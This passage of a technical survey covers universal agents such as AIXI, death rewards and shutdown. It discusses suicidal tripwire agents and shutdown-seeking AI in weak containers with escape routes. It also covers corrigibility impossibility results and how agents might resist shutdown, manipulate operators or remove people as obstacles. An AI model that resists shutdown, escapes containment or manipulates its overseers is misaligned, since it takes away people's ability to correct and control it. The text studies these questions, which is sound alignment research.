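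Uncertain death complicates Theorem 8 in a similar way. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step for living, and can instead attempt suicide, which works half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −R for that step. At γ = 0.9, trying until it succeeds has value −0.05R/0.55, which is better than −1 when R is below 11. If R is above 11, the agent goes on living, although all its rewards are negative and death would be an improvement.

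AIμ knows which actions kill, but a Bayesian agent has only its mixture's estimate of the probability that an action kills. For AIXI this estimate is never exactly 1, because its mixture always includes some program that returns another percept. AIXI can therefore take a fatal action that AIμ would avoid. Suppose a safe action gives reward 0.8 forever, and AIXI believes that an untried action gives reward 1 forever with probability 0.99 and kills with probability 0.01. The untried action has value 0.99, so AIXI takes it. If the action does kill, AIXI dies even though rewards are non-negative and a certainly safe alternative was available.

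An agent that seeks death can correct its mistakes more easily than one that avoids it. Suppose one of two buttons kills, the agent has no idea which, and each step of life gives a reward of −1. The agent presses one button. If it survives, it knows that the other is fatal and presses that one next. An agent that wants to live cannot correct the mistake of pressing the fatal button, because it dies.

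### The suicidal agent as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues point out that the reward range sets the strength of a universal agent's drive to preserve itself, and they tentatively propose using the range as a safety device against an agent that repeatedly improves its own design until it is far more intelligent than people. One standard idea is a tripwire, which stops a system when it meets a warning condition that someone has specified. Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition would hold up against a sufficiently intelligent agent, and their proposal doesn't need one. A designer makes the agent suicidal, so it destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve itself.

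Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent values death above the best life it can get.
2. While it is too weak to end itself, it does useful work.
3. It becomes able to end itself before it becomes dangerous.
4. It then does so immediately, without harming anyone else.

Theorem 8 supports the premise about the agent's values, but only for AIμ with negative rewards. Martin and colleagues warn that their agents are incomputable and that the agents people build may behave differently. Another difficulty is that a reward function learned from human comparisons may have an arbitrary additive constant, which could easily make the agent value life above death.

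The shift identity supports the premise about useful work. If no policy can affect how long the agent lives, lowering all living rewards equally does not change which policy is best, so a suicidal agent works exactly as an ordinary one would. Once the agent sees any way to bring about its own death, however long it would take, preparing to die competes with the work.

The theorems do not cover the order in which an agent gains its abilities. If a designer makes self-destruction easy, the agent may end itself before doing anything useful, but if self-destruction is hard, the agent may become dangerous before it can end itself.

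Martin and colleagues themselves worry about the last premise. They write that a suicidal agent is a safety risk in itself, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. This is because the formulas assign every certain death a value of 0, so AIμ is indifferent between switching itself off and blowing up the building. If the switch has a 1% chance of failing and the explosion has none, AIμ with negative rewards prefers the explosion.

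### Shutdown-seeking AI

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that can switch itself off at once "suicidal", and describes it as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson would make the system useful by putting obstacles between it and its off switch. To guard against hacking, the shutdown button could sit in a safe with a cryptographic lock. To guard against internet access, the instructions for shutting down could be on a website. A system without the dangerous ability can get shut down only by doing what people ask, while a system that acquires the ability uses it to switch itself off.

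Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easier to specify as a goal than something like human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing power falling below a threshold, and could train a system by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. They accept that the system might come to care about the button itself and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it can press the button without shutting down. One remedy they suggest is the approach of Martin and colleagues, in which the agent seeks death because its rewards are negative throughout its life, which doesn't depend on any button.

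*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way the training can go wrong. An agent whose goal is shutdown has reason to take steps towards it. If the agent mistakes the value of those steps for reward, it collects a little reward for each one and may stay on indefinitely to collect more.

Goldstein and Robinson also claim that shutdown has an advantage over goals that an agent can never be sure it has reached. An agent that must make a thousand paperclips can always count them again, or make more in case it miscounted, and might use up enormous resources doing so. An agent that has shut down can't do anything further, and no agent can wrongly believe that it has shut down, since it must be running to have beliefs. But before it attempts shutdown, an agent that fears failure, or fears that people will later switch it back on, has a reason to remove obstacles, which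 may include people. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower humanity is risky for the agent, and that a reasonable attempt at shutdown is usually more reliable. They are more concerned about an agent that regards all copies of itself as itself, which might try to destroy the world to make sure that every copy is gone.

Nate Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, which introduced the problem of building agents that people can switch off. They argued that an agent that wants to be off will manipulate people into switching it off, for example by doing harm. People can normally deter a harmful system by threatening to turn it off, but that would not deter an agent that wants to be off.

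Goldstein and Robinson see this as a design problem. If a system meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures in order to be shut down, its operators shut it down and change the environment so that it gets less utility from misbehaving than from working. They suggest a "slow shutdown", in which the operators cut the system's computing power, leaving it nearly off but unable to hasten its own shutdown. This approach works for disturbing pictures but is much less convincing when the first misbehaviour is a catastrophe, because the operators then have no chance to improve the environment.

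Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes a system whose primary goal is to shut down and whose secondary goal, if it fails at that, is to be helpful. In reward terms, the value of death, d, is higher than the value of any life the agent could lead, and the secondary goal determines how those lives rank. The system sits inside a deliberately weak container, with an off switch just outside it and a much stronger container around both.

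Conitzer sketches a theorem that nobody will ever build a dangerous system if certain assumptions hold. The first is that for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape from the weak container. The others are that people test a system between these two levels before building stronger ones, that this system escapes and immediately switches itself off, and that people then stop development. No dangerous system is built, because the test that comes before it ends development. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and uses them to show where the plan could fail. Abilities might jump past the test level, or a company might respond to the shutdown by strengthening the weak container and carrying on.

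Conitzer also considers whether the system would waste its time trying to escape. Suppose working gives a reward of −0.5 per step, while searching for a way out gives −1 and succeeds with probability q per step, after which the agent is off and receives 0. If values are scaled by 1 − γ, working forever is worth −0.5 and searching until it succeeds is worth −(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − q)). Searching is then better if q is above 1/9 when γ = 0.9, and if q is above 1/99 when γ = 0.99. A more patient agent therefore keeps searching even when escape is much less likely. Conitzer expects that designers can arrange things so that giving up soon becomes the agent's best option, which in this example means keeping q low and making sure the agent knows it.

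An agent that keeps searching might also find a way out years later, after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends escape routes that a system finds either right away or never.

### Indifference to shutdown

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. As Goldstein and Robinson describe the approach, which draws on work by Stuart Armstrong, the agent has a normal utility function and a second one that assigns value to being off. Which one counts depends on whether a human presses a button. The designers adjust the weights so that, before anyone presses the button, the agent is always indifferent to whether someone will press it.

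A constant death reward can't keep an agent indifferent to shutdown as its prospects change. With d = 0.5, an agent resists shutdown when its future is worth 0.8 and seeks it when that value falls to 0.2. Indifference requires a death reward of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. In general, the reward must equal the agent's own current estimate of what continuing is worth. Goldstein and Robinson concede that indifference removes the motive for manipulation, but they think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to have such precise weights than to train one that wants to be off.

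*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of the button, even when they lose something by doing so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents a version of one of the theorems, about an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent makes a press less likely if it prefers what it expects without one, and more likely if it prefers what it expects after one. The conditions include transitive preferences, planning by working backwards from later choices, and indifference to the act of tampering itself. A reward maximiser meets them if its rewards don't depend on whether it has tampered with the button. The theorem therefore extends the comparison of V* with d to agents that may have no reward function.

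Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related impossibility result about agents that maximise a single discounted reward. His environments contain an off action that leads to a state with reward 0 forever, which is exactly a death state with d = 0. They also contain an action that lets the agent replace all later rewards with a very high constant, and catastrophic states that people consider bad but that pay positive rewards. Across all such environments, no single reward function meets all five of the criteria that Nayebi takes from Soares and colleagues:

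- The agent shuts down when asked.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not try to bring about a press.
- Any agents it builds also respect shutdown.
- It otherwise pursues its normal goal.

The off action's role follows from the rule for certain death. An agent that maximises reward has a motive to resist shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, which is always the case in a catastrophe that keeps giving positive rewards. Making all the rewards negative wouldn't solve this, because the agent would then press its own off button and break the third criterion.

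Nayebi's solution splits the reward into five parts with very different weights. In the one-step version, the heaviest part gives +1 if the agent waits for a human decision, and −1 if it either acts without waiting or switches itself off. The ordinary task reward is bounded and has the smallest weight, so no gain from the task can make up for failing to wait. He proves that an optimal agent then always waits. The designer doesn't have to choose the right death reward, because the agent is penalised both for acting without waiting and for switching itself off.

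In another approach, which Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length and to choose at random among the lengths. A reward shift adds the same total to any two histories of equal length, so such an agent's preferences don't depend on the shift or on d. Thorstad objects that longer lives are often better, because the agent can do more good in them, and that this agent ignores this. In his example, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five, which gives the agent time to collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

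### How many reward functions favour shutdown

So far the death reward has been 0 or a number the designer chose. Another approach is to treat it as unknown and work out how often shutdown would be the best option. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the best-known version of this argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself and compare it with parts of the environment where the agent can still move around. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the part with more options as favour the part with fewer. They conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

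How often an agent avoids shutdown depends on how the model treats the death reward. Suppose a very patient agent can shut down or settle permanently in any of nine other states. If all ten rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is the best option with probability 1/10. If the shutdown reward is instead fixed, as it is at 0 in AIXI's formulas, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on where the other nine rewards lie relative to it. With the shutdown reward at 0, shutdown is never best if the other rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and always best if they are uniform between −1 and 0. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, shutdown is best only when all nine are negative, which has probability 1/512.

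Thorstad makes a different objection. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. By the same theorem, the best state is then in Dreamland under most shuffles of the rewards. In the example with ten states, if Dreamland has 91 states that the agent can settle in, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 91/100. If the theorem predicts what agents will do, then offering them Dreamland solves the problem. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would value all those states about equally, then counting states is also little help in predicting how agents will treat shutdown. Thorstad adds that an agent maximises its own rewards, not a shuffled version of them.

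Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that if all reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely, agents that accept shutdown in new situations are rare. If a learned reward function makes shutdown the best choice in a situation the agent never met in training, the reward of the shutdown state can be swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. For a discount factor γ close enough to 1, shutdown is then no longer the best choice. The swapped function fits the training data equally well because neither state appeared in training. Each further state of this kind provides another swapped function, so the functions that favour shutdown are outnumbered.

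In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. He argues that current AI systems generalise much as people do. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake either, even if they have never seen one before.

He also argues that these results leave out what an agent can learn from a request to shut down. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and a Bayesian agent should update on it. Suppose the death reward is 0, and the agent thinks that continuing will either go well and give a reward of 0.5 per step or end in a catastrophe that gives −1 per step. If the probability of catastrophe is q, the expected reward of continuing is 0.5 − 1.5q per step, so the agent prefers shutdown when q is above 1/3. At q = 1%, continuing is worth 0.485 and the agent prefers to stay on. If an urgent request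 raises q to 40%, continuing is worth −0.1 and the agent prefers shutdown.

This reply to the theorems also depends on the constant. If we add 1 to both living rewards and leave the death reward at 0, continuing becomes worth 1.5 − 1.5q, which is positive for every q below 1. Such an agent may believe the warning completely and still prefer to stay on, unless it is certain of the catastrophe.

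## Missing probability read as ignorance instead of death

When a program in AIXI's mixture stops printing, Martin and colleagues take this as a prediction that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter propose that such a program may make no prediction from that point on, just as a ten-day weather forecast makes no prediction about the eleventh day. On this reading, the missing probability measures what the agent doesn't know, and the mixture can combine predictions well even if none of the programs is literally true.

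### A set of distributions instead of one

Imprecise probability theory uses credal sets to represent beliefs that are too vague for a single probability distribution. A credal set contains all the distributions the agent leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* likens the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that her theory, infra-Bayesianism, uses such sets because the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

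Wyeth and Hutter turn a semimeasure ν into a credal set called its core, which contains every ordinary distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as ν does. Suppose only two percepts are possible after some action, and ν gives 0.5 to the first and 0.3 to the second. The core then contains every distribution in which the first percept has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second has the rest. Over many steps, the probability missing after a history can go only to continuations of that history, in any proportions.

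### The Choquet integral

An agent with a single distribution maximises its expected reward, but an agent with a set of distributions needs another rule. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. When the total reward is never negative, the integral is the area under a curve that shows, for each threshold b from 0 upwards, the probability that the total is guaranteed to reach b. With an ordinary distribution, this area is the expected total. With a semimeasure, missing probability counts towards a threshold only if every possible continuation reaches it.

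In the earlier two-step machine, for example, each step gives a reward of 1 with weight 1/2 and loses 20% of the remaining probability. Suppose the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. A total of at least 1/2 is then guaranteed once the first reward arrives, which has probability 0.8. A total above 1/2 also requires the second reward, and both arrive with probability 0.64. The area is 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.64 = 0.72, the same as the standard recursive value.

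The Choquet integral is also the lowest expected total under any distribution in the core. In the example, the expected total ranges from 0.72, when all the missing probability is assigned to rewards of 0, to 1, when it is all assigned to rewards of 1. An agent that maximises the integral therefore chooses the policy with the best worst case, which is called a max-min rule. Lecture slides from NC State (2022) give a formula for finite cases, which multiplies each block of probability by the worst value it could be assigned to and adds up the products.

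Wyeth and Hutter prove that the integral equals the recursive value whenever there are finitely many possible rewards, the smallest of which is 0. The worst continuation of any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as no reward at all. An agent that treats missing probability as death therefore ranks all policies the same way as one that treats it as ignorance and prepares for the worst.

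### A death reward that moves with the others

The two agents differ when the lowest possible reward is not 0. The Choquet integral treats missing probability as the lowest possible reward at every later step, so it sets d to that reward. Adding a constant c to all rewards raises the lowest one by c. The expected total under every distribution in the core then rises by c, and so does their minimum, so every policy gains the same amount and the agent's preferences don't change.

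The suicidal reversal therefore disappears. If rewards lie between −1 and 0, an action that is certain to end the percepts is worth −1 under the Choquet integral instead of 0, and no action can be worth less. Wyeth and Hutter also consider policies that sometimes fail to produce an action, and note that an agent with this kind of value never prefers them. The tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggest would not work on such an agent, because no reward range makes the agent want its percepts to end.

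In the perilous environment, taking the risk gives a reward of 2 and an even chance of ending. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. The risky policy has an expected discounted lifetime of 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 is valued at this worst reward. The policy is therefore worth 2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3, while playing safe is worth 1. Adding a constant c to every reward changes these values to 4/3 + c and 1 + c, so the risky policy is still better by 1/3.

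This agent is consistent, but it isn't cautious. It takes a risk that the standard agent refuses at c = 0, because the worst outcome it considers possible is the reward it would get by playing safe. The result depends heavily on which rewards the designer lists as possible, including rewards that the environment never pays:

| Lowest reward on the list | Value of always taking the risk | Value of always playing safe | Better policy |
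|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | Safe |

Adding an unused reward of 0 to the list of possible rewards makes a risk-taking agent cautious. Shifting all rewards by the same amount no longer changes the agent's choices, but changing the list does, so its attitude to risk still depends on an arbitrary convention.

### Negative rewards and computability

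If negative rewards are possible, the Choquet integral and the recursive value no longer agree. When a history ends, the recursive value counts only the rewards so far, while the Choquet integral assumes the worst continuation, which would lower the total. In an informal post, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Cole Wyeth suggests that anyone who accepts the ignorance reading should then use the Choquet integral instead of the recursive formula.

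Negative rewards also make the recursive value harder to compute. The algorithm that approximates it from below relies on non-negative rewards. If all rewards are negative, the estimate falls whenever the algorithm finds more probability, and if rewards are mixed, the estimate can rise or fall. In both cases, the algorithm never has a guaranteed lower bound.

An algorithm can approximate the Choquet integral from below by starting with the worst case everywhere. Each percept it finds replaces a worst case with something at least as good, so the estimate never falls. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for continuous, non-negative utilities that an algorithm can also approximate from below. The result covers the value of the best policy as well as that of a given one. Adding a constant to the rewards adds the same constant to the integral, so the method also works for negative rewards with a known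 lower limit.

The practical gain is small, because Leike and Hutter's result on slightly suboptimal versions of AIXI needs only estimates that converge, from below or otherwise. Wyeth and Hutter think approximation from below could help prove the convergence of AIXI*tl*, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Approximation from below can fail when an agent updates on its history, because the agent divides by the probability of that history, and the quotient of two rising estimates can fall. The agent can leave out the division, because the divisor is the same for every policy and doesn't affect their ranking.

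### Utilities for histories that end

A designer who keeps the death reading can instead explicitly choose the value of a history that ends in death. Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history and need not involve rewards. On the death reading, some histories are finite, so the utility function must cover these too. For example, it could count the rewards received before death and add d times the remaining discount weight.

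The Choquet value is a special case of assigning utilities to finite histories, in which each finite history gets the utility of its worst infinite continuation. Mathematically, reading missing probability as ignorance differs from reading it as death only in the utility assigned to a history that stops. Once these utilities are set, the agent maximises expected utility under a single probability distribution, as in the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

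But choosing these utilities freely can make the agent's value harder to compute. The probability that a history ends at exactly a given point is the probability of reaching that point minus the probability of going on. As an algorithm finds more programs that go on, its estimate of this difference can fall, so no algorithm can in general approximate the difference from below. For reward sums, this problem does not arise if d is no higher than the lowest living reward, because discovering that the agent survives then never lowers the estimated value.

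Utilities must also be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly equal utility. Wyeth and Hutter show why with an agent that can press a button once, at any step t, for an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a larger reward, but an agent that never presses gets nothing, so there is no best policy.

### Whether missing probability tracks danger

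In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post that accompanies the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been "sufficiently justified". Wyeth gives the reasons in *I “invented” semimeasure theory*, arguing that the interpretation fails in both directions.

A history can end without the agent dying. A program that stops after a simple history is short and therefore has a large weight, so the mixture makes endings likely mainly at points where the history so far has a short description. The moment of the agent's destruction may be one such point, since it happens only once and is easy to describe, but many others have nothing to do with danger.

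The agent can also die without its history ending. AIXI is modelled as separate from its environment, so it could predict that after its body is destroyed, its cameras will show black and its actions will have no effect. This is a trap in the usual sense, and the percepts continue forever. The death reward still matters a great deal, but here it is the reward the agent expects from broken equipment.

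Wyeth also points out that any program that approximates the mixture has extra missing probability, because some programs in the mixture haven't run long enough to print their next symbol. If that missing probability were a chance of death, a faster computer would lower an agent's estimated risk of dying.

The main argument for reading missing probability as death is that this fits the formalism. Martin and colleagues also take the agreement between their two definitions of death as a sign that they have captured something general about death. The agreement is good evidence that the definitions are coherent, but it doesn't show that the missing probability in AIXI's mixture comes from hazards. Still, if the true environment can end, the mixture includes a semimeasure that describes it correctly, so part of the missing probability may well represent death, though the formulas don't separate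 this part from the rest.

### Why assume the worst?

Even if missing probability is ignorance, it doesn't follow that an agent should prepare for the worst, as Wyeth and Hutter concede at the end of their paper. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing with a credal set, including max-min. Another is max-max, which picks the policy with the highest best-case value. If the possible rewards in the perilous environment are 0, 1 and 2, the value of the risky policy ranges from 2/3 to 2 depending on the distribution, so a max-min agent chooses the safe policy and a max-max agent chooses the risky one.

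Wyeth offers one technical argument for pessimism in *I “invented” semimeasure theory*. For any simple history, there is a short program that behaves normally up to that point and then produces the worst possible percepts for ever. Because the program is short, it gets a good deal of weight, at least if the worst percepts are computable and don't depend on the agent's actions. But a similar program produces the best percepts, so the argument supports a rule that weighs the worst and best cases together. A reader of the post replied that an agent can't optimise what it is ignorant about, so it should expect results well below what it usually achieves. This reply supports expecting mediocre results, which are still far better than the lowest possible reward for ever.

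### Renormalising

The remaining option is to remove the gap with Solomonoff normalisation, which divides the probability of each possible next percept by the sum of them all, so that they add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. The agent then ignores programs that make no prediction. In the perilous environment, the risky policy is therefore worth 2, because the calculation leaves out the 50% chance that the percepts end. Shifting the rewards doesn't change the agent's preferences, but if the ending really is death, the agent does nothing to avoid it. The method is also undefined for an action that is certain to end the percepts, because the sum is then 0.

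The best argument for normalising comes from prediction. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. A good predictor should learn to predict the even bits. The paper shows that Solomonoff's original predictor M fails to do so on some of these sequences, but the normalised version succeeds. If M gives 0.6 to the correct bit and 0.01 to the wrong one, with 0.39 missing, normalising raises the probability of the correct bit to about 0.98. The sequences never end, so the missing 0.39 is a poor estimate of the chance that they will. Wyeth regards the result as support for treating missing probability as unallocated.

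In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) think that some versions of M fail in this way, but not all. For the normalised predictor, they prove that the sum of the squared errors on the predictable bits stays finite, although their bound grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly.

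Normalisation has its own drawbacks. Leike and Hutter report that an algorithm can approach the normalised version of M only in the limit, and its estimates may rise and fall. There are also other ways to share out the missing probability, such as normalising each environment separately before mixing them, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical one.

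## What a surviving agent comes to believe about its risk of death

Whether an agent takes a risk depends on how bad death would be for it and on how likely it thinks death is. A Bayesian agent has to estimate the probability of death from its history, which contains only steps it survived. Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about how this estimate changes over time.

### A risky world and its safe twin

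Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if its semimeasure loss, which they interpret as the chance of death, is 0 after every history, and risky otherwise. Solomonoff normalisation turns a risky environment into a safe one by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts until they add up to 1. Suppose that in a risky environment the agent receives percept A with probability 0.6, receives percept B with probability 0.3, and dies with probability 0.1. In the normalised environment, it receives A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and never dies.

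Theorem 9 shows that if the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimated probability of death tends to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. This happens because the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, which add up to 1, leaving no probability for death.

By Theorem 10, if the true environment is risky and its twin is also among the candidates, the weight of the true environment relative to its twin never rises. By Bayes's rule, each percept multiplies this ratio by the percept's probability in the risky environment divided by its probability in the twin. This factor equals the chance of surviving the step, whichever percept arrives. In the example, it is 0.6/(2/3) = 0.9 for A and 0.3/(1/3) = 0.9 for B. On a step without danger, the factor is 1, so the ratio stays the same. Only the agent's death could raise the ratio, but a dead agent can't update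 its beliefs. Representing death as an explicit death state doesn't change this, because the percepts of a living agent keep the same probabilities.

By Theorem 11, if the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimated probability of death on the path it actually takes still tends to 0. The proof shows that AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe twin. The expected sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between the two sets of predictions is at most ln 2 × K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. If K is 1,000, the sum is at most about 693.

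Martin and colleagues write that a surviving agent's estimate of its risk of death tends to 0 regardless of the true risk, but the theorem guarantees this only with probability 1 under the true environment. If the hazard is 10% at every step, the agent's chance of living forever is 0, so the theorem describes no agent that will exist. If an agent does live forever, the true hazard also tends to 0 with probability 1, so its estimate is right in the end. The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem, because its bound also holds under the twin's probabilities, which cover endless histories with a constant hazard. The practical concern is an agent that survives a real danger for some time and then dies of it.

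If missing probability means ignorance, as Wyeth and Hutter propose, Theorem 11 is encouraging because it implies that this ignorance disappears as AIXI learns.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent gives equal prior weight to two worlds. In one, it has a 10% chance of dying at each step, and in the other, it never dies. Its estimated risk of dying on the first step is half of 10%, or 5%. After it survives n steps, the odds of the dangerous world against the safe one are 0.9ⁿ to 1.

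| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long in the dangerous world | Weight on the dangerous world | Estimated hazard of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

As the agent survives, the odds that it is in the dangerous world are multiplied by exactly its chance of surviving that long there. An agent in the dangerous world can therefore be badly misled only if it has been very lucky. About 1 agent in 194 survives 50 steps there and comes to believe that the hazard is 0.05%. Smaller hazards take longer to discount, but misleading an agent to the same degree takes just as much luck. Survival lowers the odds tenfold in about 22 steps if the hazard is 10% and in about 2,300 steps if it is 0.1%, and in both cases only one agent in ten lives that long.

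A more pessimistic prior delays the fall in the agent's estimated risk of death but does not prevent it. If the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the dangerous world, its estimate is still 3.4% after 50 survivals but below 0.03% after 100. Compared with even odds, this prior delays the fall by about 44 survivals.

The estimate approaches 0 only if the agent considers a world without danger, or worlds with ever smaller dangers. If it considers only hazards of 10% and 5%, survival lowers its estimate from 7.5% towards 5%. If it initially considers every hazard from 0 to 100% equally plausible, its estimate after n survivals is 1/(n + 2), which is 8.3% after 10 steps and 1.9% after 50. Martin and colleagues assume that the safe twin is among the candidates. They consider this assumption mild for AIXI because its class of environments is so large, but they note that Theorem 11 relies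 on AIXI's prior and doesn't apply to Bayesian agents in general.

### Is the survivor making a mistake?

Martin and colleagues call the result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since AIXI only experiences histories in which it is still alive. Before the first step in the example, the agent gives the dangerous world a weight of 50%. If it survives, the weight falls to 47.4%, and if it dies, the evidence supports a weight of 100%. Survival has a probability of 95% and death 5%, so the two weights average to 50%, as they must for a Bayesian. But no agent is left to hold the 100% belief, so the weight that agents hold only falls.

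The survivors' estimates are accurate for the group as a whole. If 2,000 such agents start out, half of them in each world, then after 50 steps about 5 are still alive in the dangerous world and all 1,000 in the safe one. On average, about 0.5 of these 1,005 survivors will die at the next step, or 0.05%, which is what each of them estimates. An agent might instead refuse to count its survival as evidence, because it could never have observed anything else. Its estimate would then stay at 5%, about a hundred times too high for the survivors as a group.

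Researchers who study human extinction have had a similar argument. According to the Effective Altruism Forum, a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term *anthropic shadow* for the way our own existence hides certain catastrophes from the record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) has a toy model in which a past catastrophe had a prior probability P, and human beings had a probability Q of existing if it happened. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, Bayes's rule gives a 9% probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we are here. The paper concludes that people tend to underestimate the true risk. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disputes that using the historical record in this way leads to a selection bias like survivorship bias.

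In the toy model, 9% is the correct probability that our own past contains the catastrophe. It would be a bad estimate of how often such catastrophes happen to planets in general, which is 50% by assumption. The Bayesian agent doesn't confuse the two because it compares how probable its survival was under each possible hazard, so its estimate is correct given its evidence.

An agent's beliefs can be right on average across the worlds in its prior and still lead it to take deadly risks in a dangerous one. Take the perilous environment with 10 added to every reward, so the safe action gives 11 and the risky one 12. Suppose the risky action either kills with probability 10% each time or never kills, and the agent considers both equally likely. With the halving weights, always taking the risk is worth 9.82 if the danger is real and 12 if it isn't. The average is 10.91, which is less than 11,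 so the agent plays safe. But if only the risky action is available for the first two steps and the agent survives both, its weight on the danger falls to 45%, and always taking the risk is worth 11.02. The agent then takes the risk at every step, since each further survival lowers its estimate of the danger. If the danger is real, it has about a 35% chance of surviving the next ten steps, whereas AIμ would have returned to the safe action as soon as it could.

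A designer who knows the danger is real should therefore not rely on the agent to keep believing in it. A strong prior helps for a while, and so does a lower death reward, which makes the agent accept less risk whatever its estimate of the danger.

### The agent that never jumps

If the safe action is available from the start in this example, the agent always takes it. It therefore learns nothing about the risky action and keeps assigning 50% probability to the danger.

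Martin and colleagues make the same point with the example of a cliff. One action always keeps the agent alive and returns the same percept. The other, jumping off the cliff, is certain to kill it. AIXI never jumps, so it never takes a step on which the true environment and a safe alternative environment make different predictions. Its belief that jumping might kill it therefore never weakens, even though it becomes certain that it won't die. This is consistent with Theorem 11, which only covers the actions AIXI actually takes.

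The claim that AIXI never jumps assumes that it starts with a high enough probability that the cliff is fatal. If walking on gives a reward of 0.8 per step, a jump that doesn't kill gives 1, and death gives 0, the agent jumps as soon as it assigns a probability below 20% to the cliff being fatal.

The agent's fear of the cliff can also weaken before it jumps if its candidate worlds link different dangers. Suppose it considers only two worlds, one in which everyday hazards kill with probability 10% per step and the cliff is also fatal, and one in which nothing can kill it. If it cannot avoid the everyday hazards, each step it survives is evidence that the cliff is safe. Starting from equal weights, the weight on the first world drops below 20% after 14 survivals, and the agent jumps. So the cliff example is reassuring only if the agent's prior treats the cliff's danger as independent of the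 other dangers.

### Can AIXI represent its own destruction?

The agent's candidates have so far included its death, but Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, doubts that AIXI's candidates do so in any useful sense. The essay develops an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky through a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. Its central example is a robot that runs an approximation of AIXI and drops an anvil on its own computer because it does not predict that this would end its existence.

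The argument starts from AIXI's position outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it, whereas a real robot's policy is stored in physical memory, which an anvil can destroy.

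Bensinger thinks AIXI can't learn about death the way people do. People who see others die can conclude that they are mortal too, because they regard themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI can predict what happens to other machines when anvils hit them. But it is not computable and considers only computable environments, so none of the environments it considers contains a complete copy of AIXI, and it has no basis for inferring that the same would happen to it.

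Bensinger also argues that AIXI would always consider an end to all its percepts improbable. For any program that matches the history so far and then stops, there is a simpler one that matches it and continues, and an agent whose percepts have never stopped has no evidence for the more complicated one. Bensinger compares this to a person who has burned and cut themselves several times this morning while making toast. They have reason to expect another injury if they try again, but little reason to expect the universe to cease to exist.

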